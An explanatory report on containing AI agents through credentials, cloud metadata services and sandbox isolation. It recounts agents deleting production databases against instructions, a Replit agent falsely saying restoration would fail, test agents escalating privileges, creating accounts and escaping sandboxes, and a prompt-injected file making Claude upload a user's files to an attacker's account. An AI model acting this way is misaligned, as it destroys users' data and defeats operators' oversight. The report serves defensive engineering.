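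Parisel's example uses an invented company and a threshold set to match the distance between finance and engineering. It shows that the definitions can be applied, but not whether the flagged pairs tend to cause incidents or how many false alarms a real company would get. Parisel leaves the choice of thresholds and the accuracy of the screening to future work. A test seems feasible, since Parisel evaluated an earlier model of cloud permissions on a large customer account in Microsoft's Azure in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities* (2026). In *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), Zabolotnii accepts Parisel's diagnosis but would instead keep ordinary permissions and add a veto that blocks an action whenever a mandatory check fails or can't be completed.

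### Arrows nobody drew

A graph of what an agent could reach contains only the connections that somebody knew about. Microsoft points out that a flaw in a machine lets an attacker create new connections, and that a password reused in two places is a hidden connection. In July 2026, the test agents created a new connection to the internet by exploiting a flaw in the package store that nobody had reported.

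Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013) propose a partial remedy in *k-Zero Day Safety*. An operator can't list unknown flaws, but can count how many different ones an attacker would need to reach a given system. They call this number *k*. In the invented company, removing the cluster key appears to cut the agent's reach to two systems. But if the package cache still has a network connection to the cluster, one unknown flaw in the cluster's software could restore the agent's access to the other eight, so *k* for the customer database is only 1.

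Adding a backup machine can lower the count, depending on where the machine is placed. In one constructed network, an attacker needs two unknown flaws to take over a server, so *k* is 2. A backup in one position leaves *k* at 2, because the same flaw would open both machines. In a second position, *k* falls to 1, because the backup's own connection to the server creates an easier path. In a third position, an attacker needs three flaws to take over both machines.

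Wang and colleagues reason that an attacker is much less likely to have several unknown flaws available at once than to have one. That depends on how hard flaws are to find. Requiring a second flaw makes success twenty times less likely if an attacker has a 5% chance of finding each one independently, but only halves the chance of success if each has a 50% chance of being found. A given value of *k* will therefore offer less protection as agents get better at finding flaws. The method also treats all unknown flaws as equally likely and covers only attacks over a network. Wang and colleagues had not evaluated it in the field.

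Poorly describing a known connection can do as much harm as missing one. Jiang and colleagues built a system that limits where data may go as an agent passes it from tool to tool. The system relies on written descriptions of what each tool does. It blocked every attack in their tests when experts wrote the descriptions, but only 27.3% of attacks with naive descriptions.

An accurate graph would also help an attacker. Dunagan and colleagues studied only one organisation in detail because the data shows how to compromise its machines. The operator should therefore prevent the agent from accessing the graph, although an agent that maintains the company's infrastructure code could probably reconstruct much of it.

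## Credentials that a cloud machine hands to whatever runs on it

A cloud machine often has a metadata service, an address reachable from inside the machine that gives out the machine's settings and temporary credentials. Any program that can contact the address can normally get the credentials, including code that an agent has just written. An operator working out what an agent can reach would normally look for keys stored in files, and that search would not find these credentials.

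### How the metadata service works

Programs in a cloud often have to use other services there. For example, a web application might save users' photographs in the cloud's file store, which has to check that the application has permission. If the application uses a permanent key, somebody has to copy the key to every machine that runs the application and replace it from time to time, and anyone who sees the application's code may see the key too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) created its metadata service to avoid these problems. According to AWS's November 2019 announcement, *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*, the service spares customers from writing credentials into software or delivering them to each machine.

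An administrator creates a role, such as one that can write to the photograph store, and attaches it to the machine. When the application needs access, it sends a request to the metadata service, at an address that only software on the same machine can reach. The service returns temporary credentials for the role, which the application uses to sign its request to the photograph store. The store checks that the credentials are valid and that the role permits the action. The application requests new credentials before the old ones expire, so nobody has to store a password.

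The service decides whether to grant a request based only on where it came from. As Datadog Security Labs' *EC2 instance without IMDSv2 enforced* points out, any application on the machine can request the role's credentials. The service does not check which program is asking or who wrote it, because the administrator attached the role to the whole machine.

The role therefore has to cover everything that any program on the machine needs. Suppose a machine runs ten programs, each of which needs two permissions that the others don't. The role needs 20 permissions, and each program can use all of them, including 18 it doesn't need. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) calls permissions that are automatically available in this way "ambient authority" and lists them as a key risk for agents.

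### The Capital One breach

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied the personal details of about 106 million people from the bank Capital One, which rented its servers from AWS. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Cloud Penetration Testing the Capital One Breach* describes this as arguably the first high-profile breach to exploit a metadata service.

One of the bank's servers ran a web application firewall, which inspects requests to a website and discards dangerous ones, but the bank had misconfigured it. According to *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach* by Novaes Neto, Madnick and colleagues, a peer-reviewed study based on court documents and published technical analyses, the firewall relayed Thompson's requests to its own machine's metadata service. This attack, called server-side request forgery, tricks a server into making a network request on someone else's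 behalf. Because the request came from the firewall's own machine, the service returned the credentials for the firewall's role.

Krebs on Security (2019) reported that this firewall's role could list and read the files in any of the storage folders, though a firewall has no obvious reason to read credit card applications. The stolen credentials gave access to more than 700 folders, and Thompson copied nearly 30 GB from them. Capital One encrypted its data as standard, but said that the unauthorised access had also decrypted it. Encrypting stored files gives little protection against an intruder whose credentials also allow decryption.

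The misconfigured firewall let Thompson obtain credentials, and the role's excess permissions determined how much she could do with them. Her attacks on other organisations help to separate these two causes. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), an appeal ruling on her sentence, records that she obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and stole data from at least 30 of them, downloading it "if the credentials permitted". The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) says that she copied data from folders that the stolen roles had permission to read.

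Narrow roles may well have protected some of the other 170 or so, but we can't tell how many, because both figures are minimums, the court doesn't explain each case, and Thompson may not have tried every set of credentials. She also used some of the roles to do a different kind of harm, starting new machines in customers' accounts to mine cryptocurrency at their expense.

AWS and its critics disagreed about which cause mattered. US senators Elizabeth Warren and Ron Wyden asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon, arguing that it knew or should have known about the weakness and that its competitors had already addressed it (Wyden's office summarises the letter in *Wyden and Warren to FTC*). AWS's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, had already told Wyden that the relayed request was not the primary factor. According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud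 Services*, Schmidt blamed the misconfigured firewall and permissions that were "likely broader than intended", and said the intruder could have reached the data in several other ways once past the firewall.

Schmidt's last point depends on how much control Thompson had over the server. If the firewall only relayed requests, a better metadata service would probably have stopped her. But according to the indictment, the misconfiguration allowed commands from outside to run on the server. If so, she was in much the same position as any program already running there. A role with fewer permissions would have limited the damage in either case.

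The bank's regulator, the OCC (2020), fined Capital One $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before moving major systems to the cloud. Novaes Neto and colleagues conclude that the bank had controls for issuing and managing credentials but had not applied least privilege to them.

### Amazon's second version

AWS announced version 2 of the service about four months after Capital One disclosed the breach, while describing version 1 as "fully secure". Version 1 returns credentials in response to a single ordinary web request. With version 2, a program must first request a secret session token, then include it in a header (a labelled line sent with a web request) every time it asks for settings or credentials. The token lasts up to six hours and works only on the machine where the session began.

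The opening request is of a type that websites rarely use, and AWS found that the vast majority of the misconfigured firewalls it examined do not pass such requests on. A firewall that only relayed requests, as Capital One's seems to have done, would probably have failed to get a token.

Requiring the token in later requests also helps against server-side request forgery more generally, because the attacker can often choose which address a server contacts but has little control over the rest of the request. Google's and Microsoft's metadata services require a fixed header on every request for the same reason. AWS argues that a fixed header is weaker than a session token, because it found many flaws that also let attackers set headers. That seems right, but according to the senators' letter, Google made its protection mandatory in 2013 and Microsoft in 2017, whereas AWS introduced its stronger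 protection in 2019 only as an option.

Version 2 also refuses to issue a token if the opening request has a particular header that proxies usually add. A reverse proxy is a server that passes outside requests to the machines behind it, and it normally uses this header to record the original sender's address. The header therefore suggests that a request began somewhere else, even if it arrived from the right machine.

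The last protection is a hop limit. Every network packet has a counter, and each device that forwards the packet subtracts one from it. When the counter reaches zero, the device discards the packet. Version 2 sends its session token with the counter set to 1, which is enough for a program on the machine to receive it but prevents a machine mistakenly set up as a router from forwarding it to an outsider.

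None of this helps on a machine that still accepts version 1, since an attacker can use the older version. The monitoring company Datadog has tracked the share of its customers' AWS machines that accept only version 2. It was 7% in September 2022, according to Datadog Security Labs, and a later article from the same group reported a rise from 21% in 2023 to 32% in 2024. In October 2025 it was about half, according to *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025). Datadog's 2026 study does not update the figure.

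Old machines account for much of the delay. In Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024), 42% of machines launched in the previous two weeks accepted only version 2, compared with 10% of those more than a year old. New types of AWS machine now support only version 2 by default, though customers can turn version 1 back on (InfoQ, 2023). AWS warns that machines from before mid-2024 may still accept version 1.

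In the 2024 data, 70% of machines had used only version 2 in the previous two weeks, but 32% enforced it, so at least 38% could probably have turned version 1 off without breaking anything. The average organisation enforced version 2 on 47% of its machines, compared with 32% across all machines, so organisations with many machines tended to enforce it less often.

### An agent on the machine

Version 2 is designed to accept requests from programs on the machine and reject those that originate elsewhere. An agent that runs code on the machine can therefore start a session as any other program there would, without a proxy's header or an extra network hop. The agent doesn't need to exploit a flaw, because the service is working as AWS intended.

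Enforcing version 2 is still worthwhile on machines that run agents, because other software there may relay requests. An agent that can fetch web pages but not run code could also relay them if someone uses prompt injection to send it to the metadata service's address. Version 2 should usually stop that, since a simple page-fetching tool can't send the opening request.

Expiry dates are also less useful against an agent. They limit what a thief can do after losing access to the machine, but an agent can request new credentials for as long as it runs there. At Hugging Face in July 2026, agents read a production machine's credentials from its metadata service, according to noze. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) describes malicious software packages that do the same on machines where they are installed.

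The harm then depends on the role, as it did at Capital One. Datadog's 2024 study found that fewer than 1% of AWS machines had full administrator rights, but 17.6% had excessive access to data, such as permission to read every storage folder in the account. This was much the same excess permission that Capital One's firewall had five years earlier. Google Cloud had a similar problem despite its early protection against relayed requests. A third of its machines had sensitive permissions through a default account. 13% of all Google Cloud machines could edit most of the project they belonged to, and another 20% could read all its stored files.

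Running the agent in a container may keep it from getting the machine's credentials, depending on the settings. A container often has its own network inside the machine, so a reply from the metadata service has to cross one more hop to reach it, and a hop limit of 1 stops the session token from arriving. But Amazon Linux 2023, AWS's own operating system, sets the limit to 2, which lets containers use the service, according to Datadog Security Labs. The hop limit also applies only to version 2's session token, so it doesn't protect a machine that still accepts version 1.

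Clusters make this more serious because one machine often runs dozens of applications. Datadog warned in 2024 that, by default, a single compromised container in a managed AWS or Google cluster could take the credentials of the machine it runs on. In 10% of AWS clusters, those credentials had a dangerous role, such as one with full administrator rights or access to all stored data.

### Keeping the machine's credentials from an agent

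The simplest remedy is to attach no role to a machine that runs agents. The metadata service then has no credentials to give out, whatever code the agent runs. An operator can also turn the service off, which AWS has allowed since 2019. Both measures suit a machine that only runs an agent's code and returns the results. They are harder to apply in a cluster, where machines usually need a role to join the cluster and fetch software.

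If the machine needs a role, the operator can block the sandbox's access to the metadata service with the hop limit or a firewall rule on the machine. Both measures work only while the agent stays in the sandbox. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents took control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. An agent in that position could delete a firewall rule or make the credential request from the virtual machine itself. The operator turns the service off through the control plane, so an agent that controls the machine can't turn it back on without separate permission to change the machine's configuration.

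Most useful agents need some access to cloud services, which the operator has to provide another way. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes a design for running agents on Kubernetes in which each agent has its own identity with short-lived credentials. The sandboxes that run code written by the agent get no credentials. The agent has no direct route to the cluster's controls, so it sends requests through a gateway to separate tool servers, which hold the credentials needed to carry them out. The paper reports no measurements of how often attacks succeed against the design or how much it slows agents down.

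AWS, Google and Microsoft all offer separate identities for workloads in their managed clusters, under the names EKS Pod Identity, Workload Identity Federation for GKE and Microsoft Entra Workload ID. In the earlier example with ten programs, each program would get its own two permissions instead of sharing all 20. But giving the agent its own identity does not remove the machine's role. If the agent can contact the machine's metadata service, it can use that role as well as its own identity, so an operator who adopts workload identities also has to shrink the machine's role or block the agent's access to it.

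A system that issues separate identities also needs to identify which workload is making a request. *AI Identity* (2026) describes SPIRE, a program that checks attributes of a process, such as its user account and container image, before giving it credentials. This prevents a rogue process on the same machine from getting another workload's identity just by requesting it. The ordinary metadata service on a machine makes no such check. A compromised agent would still pass the check for its own identity because it is still the same process. Code that it runs in the same container under the same account might also pass, which is a good reason to put that code in a separate sandbox.

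*Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for agents in healthcare, keeps credentials out of the agent's container and stores them in a small proxy in a neighbouring container. When the agent needs an outside service, it sends its request to the proxy, which adds the right key and forwards the request. The proxy also limits the number, destination and size of the agent's requests. A compromised agent can misuse the proxy within those limits but can't copy the key and use it somewhere else. The proxy protects only the keys it holds, so an operator would still have to block the metadata service.

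Any remaining access should come from a role with as few permissions as possible. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AWS presents its permission system as an example of least privilege enforced by infrastructure. The system works outside the model, but it enforces whatever role an administrator has written, including one as broad as Capital One's.

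Tafani-Dereeper recommends tools that flag a workload's unused permissions for removal. These tools probably work better for ordinary programs than for agents, whose needs change from task to task. A role based on an agent's past work could block a legitimate new task or keep permissions that only an old task needed, so a separate role for each kind of task seems safer. Tafani-Dereeper also warns that some harmless-looking permissions let their holder obtain a more powerful role.

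Operators can also restrict where credentials work. Cloud services normally accept valid credentials from anywhere on the internet, but a "data perimeter" refuses them unless the request comes from an expected account or network. Datadog reports that the share of organisations using data perimeters on AWS rose from 40% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. A perimeter that covers the network would stop an agent or an accomplice from using the machine's credentials elsewhere, such as from the outside base the July agents had at Modal. It would not stop the agent from using them on the machine itself, where requests come from the expected network.

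## Long-lived, shared and forgotten credentials

Unlike the temporary credentials from a metadata service, which expire on their own, many keys and tokens work until somebody revokes them. Companies keep them in configuration files, build systems and databases, where an agent may come across them while working on an unrelated task.

### How credentials accumulate

Credential sprawl is the build-up of credentials that are long-lived, shared, too powerful or forgotten. It usually comes from a series of sensible decisions. A developer who wants a script to manage a website creates a token for the hosting service, and gives it the broadest access because that is the surest to work. The developer saves the token in a file so that the script can run overnight, then moves to another project. Nobody has much reason to delete the token later, because leaving it causes no visible trouble and deleting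 a token that is still in use breaks something. If ten tokens fall out of use each month and the company deletes eight of them, it will have 72 unused tokens after three years.

The damage one credential can do depends mainly on what it gives access to, how long it lasts, who shares it and how fast its owner can revoke it. These properties affect each other. Each extra program that shares a credential is another place to steal it from. Sharing also slows revocation, because the owner has to give every program a replacement before cancelling the original, or accept that they will all stop working.

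### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 a programming agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with one request to Railway, the cloud company that hosted them. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

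Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. With no attacker involved, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and treated the deletion as a reasonable step. It used a long-lived token it had found in a file on the user's machine. PocketOS had created the token for routine work on web domains and, according to Crane, did not know that it allowed anything else.

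Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace or one project, and this one covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required. But the three kinds differ in how much of the account they cover, so a token for the project that contained the database could presumably still have deleted it. A token for domain work should only be able to change domains.

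Railway's website already held deleted data for 48 hours in case a customer changed their mind, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted it at once. Railway has since added the delay there too. It also recovered all of PocketOS's data. (This seems to be the nine-second deletion that Jarmak recounts as a case of unrecoverable backups. The backups had disappeared from the customer's view, but Railway keeps others off site.)

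An agent at Replit, a platform where people build applications by describing them, did something similar in July 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies while Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying it out. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody may change production systems. SaaStr, the business community Lemkin founded, says the agent received eleven separate warnings in capital letters.

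The freeze and the warnings were only instructions, and the agent had direct access to the production database during development. Lemkin had not realised that the preview and development versions used the same database. As Jarmak puts it, a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it successfully. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, which protects the live data however an agent interprets its instructions.

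### Tokens that other companies hold

Salesloft, which makes sales software, offers an AI chat agent called Drift that companies put on their websites. Customers could connect Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, through OAuth. OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one service a token for acting in another, and Salesloft kept these tokens.

Salesloft said that intruders had access to its GitHub account, where it stored code, at some time between March and June 2025, and then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens (Infosecurity Magazine, *Salesloft*). Google's investigators found that the thieves used these tokens to export Salesforce data from 8 August to at least 18 August (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew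 of more than 700 potential victims.

According to SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025), Salesloft stored deployment secrets in GitHub, so an intruder there could get into Salesloft's cloud, which held the tokens for customers' Salesforce records. A customer that drew a graph of its own systems would have missed most of this path, because it ran through another company's systems.

According to Larsen and colleagues, the thieves mainly wanted more credentials and searched the exported data for passwords and cloud keys. One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text of support cases, where customers had pasted them while asking for help. Cloudflare (2025) reports no suspicious use of these tokens and has replaced them all. The company had never asked customers to send secrets this way, so a list of where it stored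 keys would probably not have included its support records.

Narrow tokens did limit one part of the breach. The thieves also took tokens for Drift's email feature, but these gave access only to the Google accounts connected to Drift, not to other accounts at the same companies.

There is no sign that the chat agent misbehaved. But an agent that works across many services needs access to each of them, and the company that runs it may end up holding every customer's tokens.

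Railway was also attacked in October 2026. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker read a credential from one of Railway's build servers, the machines that turn customers' code into running applications. Railway had intended the credential only for completing builds, but an internal scheduling system also accepted it. That system stored the histories of other builds, including some customers' secrets. The attacker used the same credential to copy Railway's source code, which made further weaknesses easier to find.

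Railway shut the attacker out the next day, but by then the attacker had decrypted secrets from up to about 100,000 customer workspaces, or 1.85% of the total. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* reports that thieves used stolen keys to run up about $740,000 in AI charges. The build credential was meant to have narrow access, but a credential works on every system that accepts it, including those its owner forgot about.

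Some services don't offer their customers a narrow credential. After the Railway breach, the database company Prisma advised customers who had stored its passwords on Railway. Datta (2026), in *Railway's security incident*, explains that anyone with such a password can read and change the whole database, because Prisma has no way to limit it to reading or to certain tables. Creating a new password doesn't disable the old one, so a customer who did only that would still have been exposed.

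### OpenAI's shared login

OpenAI gave many of its research workloads the same login for its internal package store, a system that its test agents later used to reach the internet. In May 2026, agents began using this login to leave files in the store for one another, without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test found a flaw in the store's token-renewal function and used it to turn the shared login into administrator access. One of them then created a new user account. Changing the shared login would presumably not have removed that account.

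OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, after their activity brought the store down, and removed the shared login from new workloads by the next day. When many workloads share a login, the operator can't tell which of them is making a request, or cancel the login for one misbehaving agent without cutting off the rest. Separate logins would have helped with both problems, but the flaw in token renewal would have remained. Removing the shared login didn't make the store safe, since agents got out through a different flaw on 8 July.

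### Tokens that expire

Owners often revoke credentials too late, but a short-lived token expires even if nobody has noticed a problem. At Railway, an alert brought in an engineer six and a half hours after the theft, and the company took another three and a half hours to replace the credential. Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens about a week after the thieves first logged in to Cloudflare's records. OpenAI took nine days to revoke credentials after the takeover of its package store.

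Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, keeps the user's own credentials in the computer's keychain, a protected password store. The virtual machine where the agent's code runs gets a separate token for that session, with reduced permissions. Revoking this token leaves the user's login intact.

How short a credential's lifetime should be depends on how fast its holder works. Since the Drift breach, Cloudflare has replaced the secrets for its third-party integrations every week. The thieves first logged in on the evening of 12 August. They ran their main export about four and a half days later, late in the morning of 17 August, and it took less than three and a half minutes. A weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a 65% chance of falling between the login and the export. Even then, it would have helped only if the thieves couldn't go back to Salesloft's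 systems for the new token.

Expiry mainly protects against old copies of tokens, such as those in forgotten files. An agent with a valid token may act right away, and even a token that lasts fifteen minutes leaves time for a hundred deletions like the one at PocketOS.

### Doing without stored keys

At Hugging Face, the agents found many old copies of credentials in one store. It contained 136 keys, according to an account published on 31 July 2026 by Tailscale, which makes the private network software that Hugging Face used. The agents joined this network with one of those keys, a reusable key for automated test machines, and added 181 machines with it. A single-use key would have let them add at most one.

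Tailscale argues that this key didn't need to exist, and suggests workload identity as one alternative. The platform that runs a job issues a signed statement of the job's identity. The network checks the statement and admits the job for a limited time, so nobody has to store a key. An agent that takes over the job can still connect, but it has no stored key to steal and use later.

Tailscale sells some of the remedies it discusses. It says that its credential proxy, fully deployed, would have stopped the agents from reading any of the 136 keys, a claim that is hard to check from outside. Its explanation of why customers hadn't adopted such measures is more persuasive, because it doesn't flatter Tailscale's products. A vault that issues short-lived credentials takes a lot of work to set up and maintain, and most of Tailscale's customers haven't looked at credential proxies. The company also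 offers a way to tie a machine's key to its hardware, but had to turn this off by default on Linux and Windows because of problems with some users' equipment.

### Keeping keys behind a proxy

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that keeps keys away from all of a company's agents, much as the credential proxy in *Caging the Agents* does. Benkovich and Valkov both work for the company that makes the platform. Each running copy of an agent serves one user and one task. The platform creates an identity for the copy when it starts and deletes that identity when the copy stops, by default after five idle minutes. Secrets go only into the separate containers that run the agent's tools, and the agent can contact only services that a policy explicitly permits.

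The design supports a weaker claim than Benkovich and Valkov's statement that even a compromised model "cannot leak credentials or access unauthorised services". A compromised agent can still ask its tools to do anything their credentials allow. When a copy of the agent stops, its identity disappears, but its files remain for the next session, along with any secrets in them. Benkovich and Valkov compare the platform's features with those of four rivals but report no attacks against it. They list finer connection rules, enforced spending limits and wider coverage of the permission checks as unfinished.

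At PocketOS, a proxy that only forwarded requests would have hidden the account token from the agent, but the agent would still have deleted the database in the same nine seconds. The proxy also has to check what each request does, for example by allowing changes to domains and blocking deletions.

An agent can also misuse a key that belongs to someone other than its user. In a case that outsiders reported to Anthropic, a malicious file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's key for Anthropic's services. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The user's credentials never left the keychain, but the outgoing proxy allowed the upload because it checked only that the destination was Anthropic.

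Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that rejects any request to Anthropic's services that doesn't carry the machine's own session token. The proxy is there because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. An agent that took full control of the virtual machine, as OpenAI's test agents did with theirs, might be able to bypass the proxy.

### The issuer as a target

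All these remedies rely on a system that issues or holds credentials for many other systems, and an intruder gains far more by taking over that system than by stealing one key. OpenAI's agents got administrator access from the function that renewed the package store's tokens. At Hugging Face, agents used a stolen signing key to make themselves a token.

Suppose a company has 1,000 stored keys, each with a 1% chance of theft in a year, and each theft causes a loss of one unit. The expected loss is 10 units, spread over separate incidents. If the company replaces the keys with one issuer that has a 0.5% chance of compromise, the expected loss falls to 5, but a compromise causes a loss of 1,000. If it instead uses ten issuers, each covering a hundred of the old keys with the same 0.5% chance of compromise, the expected loss is still 5, but one compromised issuer causes a loss of only 100. This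 works only if the ten issuers are properly separate, since ten copies of the same software would share its flaws.

### Broad reading and narrow writing

Narrow access can make agents worse at their jobs, and occasionally more dangerous. An agent that can't see which database serves live customers may guess wrong. Abdelwahab observes that agents often don't grasp the difference between a production system and a staging copy. According to SaaStr, the Replit agent ran its destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. The concern is reasonable, though neither case proves that more information would have prevented the deletion.

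Many tasks require an agent to read far more than it needs to change, so an operator can grant read and write access separately. Anthropic says a company can deploy an agent with read-only access to a database much more broadly than one that can write to production. Replit now has its agent read production data through a read-only copy, without risk to the original. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, with evidence for each class, and permanently requiring approval for some actions.

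Approval is a boundary only if the agent doesn't get the write credential until somebody approves the action. If the agent already has the credential and is only told to ask first, it can ignore that instruction. Requiring approval for only the few most destructive actions should also leave people with fewer prompts to approve without reading. The operator may not need to require approval for actions that are easy to undo, such as deletions on Railway, which can now be reversed for 48 hours.

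Broad read access also carries risks. The Drift thieves did their damage almost entirely by reading, and the attacker at Railway got customers' secrets from the histories of old builds. An agent that can read most of a company's files will probably find a working credential, and may be able to use it to gain write access. The operator has to keep secrets out of the material the agent reads, including places like support messages where nobody meant to store them. If the material is confidential, the operator also has to limit where the agent can send it. Broad read access seems a good choice for an agent that diagnoses server faults, but a poor one for an agent that handles medical records and has an open internet connection.

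### Whose identity an agent should use

An agent can act under its user's identity or its own. Anthropic regards which it should use as an open question and suspects the answer may be a blend.

Letting an agent use the user's identity is simple, and it keeps the agent from doing anything the user could not do. But the agent gets every permission the user has, and other systems can't easily tell whether the user or the agent is acting. Railway's systems treated the deletion at PocketOS the same way they would have treated a request from one of the customer's own scripts.

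An agent with its own identity is easier to monitor and cut off. Drift had its own user account in Cloudflare's Salesforce system, so Cloudflare could disable that account without locking out staff. Because Drift had its own user, Larsen and colleagues could also advise victims to look for unusual activity by that user.

An agent that serves several people can let one of them use access meant for another. Suppose a company lets its agent read the salary file because the finance director needs help with it. A trainee who isn't allowed to open the file could then ask the agent what it contains. Security writers call this the confused deputy problem, because the agent uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

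The blend would require both the user and the agent to have permission. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take, *A* the set the agent may take and *T* the set the task needs, a session should allow only the actions in all three, *U* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*. Opening the salary file is not in the trainee's *U*, so the agent can't do it for them. A programming agent's *A* should also exclude that action, so that the agent can't open the file even when it works for the finance director, who can.

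*T* is the hardest set to define, because nobody knows in advance everything a task will need. Agyn ties each running copy to one user and one task, but somebody still has to write the policies. With Railway's newer connection for agents, the user chooses which workspaces and projects an agent may use, and Railway then issues short-lived tokens. This limit is coarser than *T*, but it would keep an agent out of projects the user hadn't chosen.

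Giving each task its own identity can also create a new kind of sprawl. A company that runs 10,000 agent sessions a day would create 3.65 million identities a year. Failing to delete even 0.1% of them would leave 3,650 forgotten identities. Deletion therefore has to be automatic, and somebody has to check that it happens.

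## Separating the agent's code from its host machine

Keeping credentials away from an agent works only if the agent's code can't access the machine that holds them. That machine, the host, may also store other users' files or run other agents, and code that escapes its sandbox can reach all of this. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the code inside them shares with the host.

### What each kind of sandbox shares

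A program makes a request to the operating system's kernel, known as a system call, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or sends data over a network. An attacker who finds a flaw in how the kernel handles these calls can often take over the whole machine, so it matters which kernel the agent's code uses.

An operating-system sandbox is the lightest form of separation. The code runs as an ordinary program on the host, and the host's kernel blocks certain requests, such as writing outside one folder. A container also gives the code its own view of the files and running programs, but the host's kernel still handles every system call.

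gVisor, an open-source program from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls, handles most of them itself, and makes its own limited requests to the host's kernel when it needs something like data from a disk. An attacker would normally have to get through gVisor before attacking the host's kernel.

A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete kernel. It shares the host's hardware and a hypervisor that emulates only a few simple devices, which leaves less code that could contain a flaw. Running the agent on separate hardware removes both of these shared layers, leaving only network connections. This separation also prevents one program from working out another's secrets by observing a shared processor, for example by timing certain operations.

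*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products on one server with their default settings: a container product, gVisor and three small virtual machines. While running the same Python job, the container used 62 different kinds of system call on the host, gVisor used 41 and the virtual machines used between 8 and 25. The paper also tested whether code inside each sandbox could read 28 details of the host, such as its processor model and disk serial numbers, which can help an attacker identify the machine and choose a flaw to exploit.

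The table combines those results with start-up times from Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Sandlock*.

| Kind of sandbox | What the code shares with the host | Host details exposed, of 28 | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel, installed software, any files the rules allow | Not tested | 6–30 ms |
| Container | Kernel | 10 | 300 ms |
| Container with gVisor | Kernel, but only through gVisor | 2 | 200 ms |
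| Small virtual machine | Hypervisor and hardware | 0 or 1 | 100 ms |
| Separate hardware | Network connections | Not tested | Not tested |

A sandbox's security depends on its settings as well as its type. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked which of 14 kernel features that past attacks had relied on were available to code inside each product. gVisor allowed 5, the container 11, and the three virtual machines 7, 11 and 12. Comparing these counts is a little unfair to the virtual machines, because code in a virtual machine attacks that machine's own kernel and, if it succeeds, still has to get past the hypervisor. But the default settings of the virtual machine that allowed 12 let code inside it use the processor's virtualisation features, which is a real weakness because it gives an attacker more to target.

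The container product had a similar problem. It started containers in a privileged mode that turned off the usual filters, and an operator would have to change the product's source code to add five of the seven extra protections the researchers examined. A more carefully configured container would be safer but would still share the host's kernel.

Update times varied even more. When researchers report a flaw privately, the makers of the underlying isolation software usually have a fix ready on the day the flaw becomes public. But some products built on that software took more than 471 days to adopt a new version. An operator who picks the strongest kind of sandbox but runs a year-old version may gain very little from that choice.

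### What isolation costs

Wang and Zheng measured start-up times only for Sandlock, an operating-system sandbox from Wang's company, and Docker, a container system. Sandlock ran a trivial command in about 6 ms, and Docker took about 44 times as long. The other times in the table are rough figures, so they don't show that containers generally start more slowly than virtual machines.

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. Starting a new container for each of 40 commands would add about 12 seconds of waiting, compared with a quarter of a second with the Sandlock sandbox. An operator can avoid most of that delay by keeping one container open for the whole session, but then every command has the same permissions. A very fast sandbox lets the operator set permissions for each step, for example by denying network access to a step that reads private data. But Wang and Zheng recommend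 a small virtual machine where hostile customers share a machine, because Sandlock offers no protection against flaws in the kernel.

Loading software usually takes much longer than setting up the isolation. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) timed a container whose software was not yet on the machine. It took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the extra software the code needed. Restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a sandbox's memory with a software package already loaded, took between 0.29 and 0.42 seconds. Preparing the software in advance will therefore probably speed up agents more than choosing a weaker sandbox would.

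Isolation can also slow down the work. In Wang and Zheng's test, a database ran at full speed in Sandlock and at about 76% of full speed in Docker. gVisor (2021) published measurements from the Chinese company Ant in which the overhead of a system call was about 800 nanoseconds under gVisor, compared with 70 without it. The gVisor figure is probably out of date. In *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, 2026), a discussion among gVisor's users, Zach Koopmans replies for the project that its current default method performs much better than the one it used six years ago.

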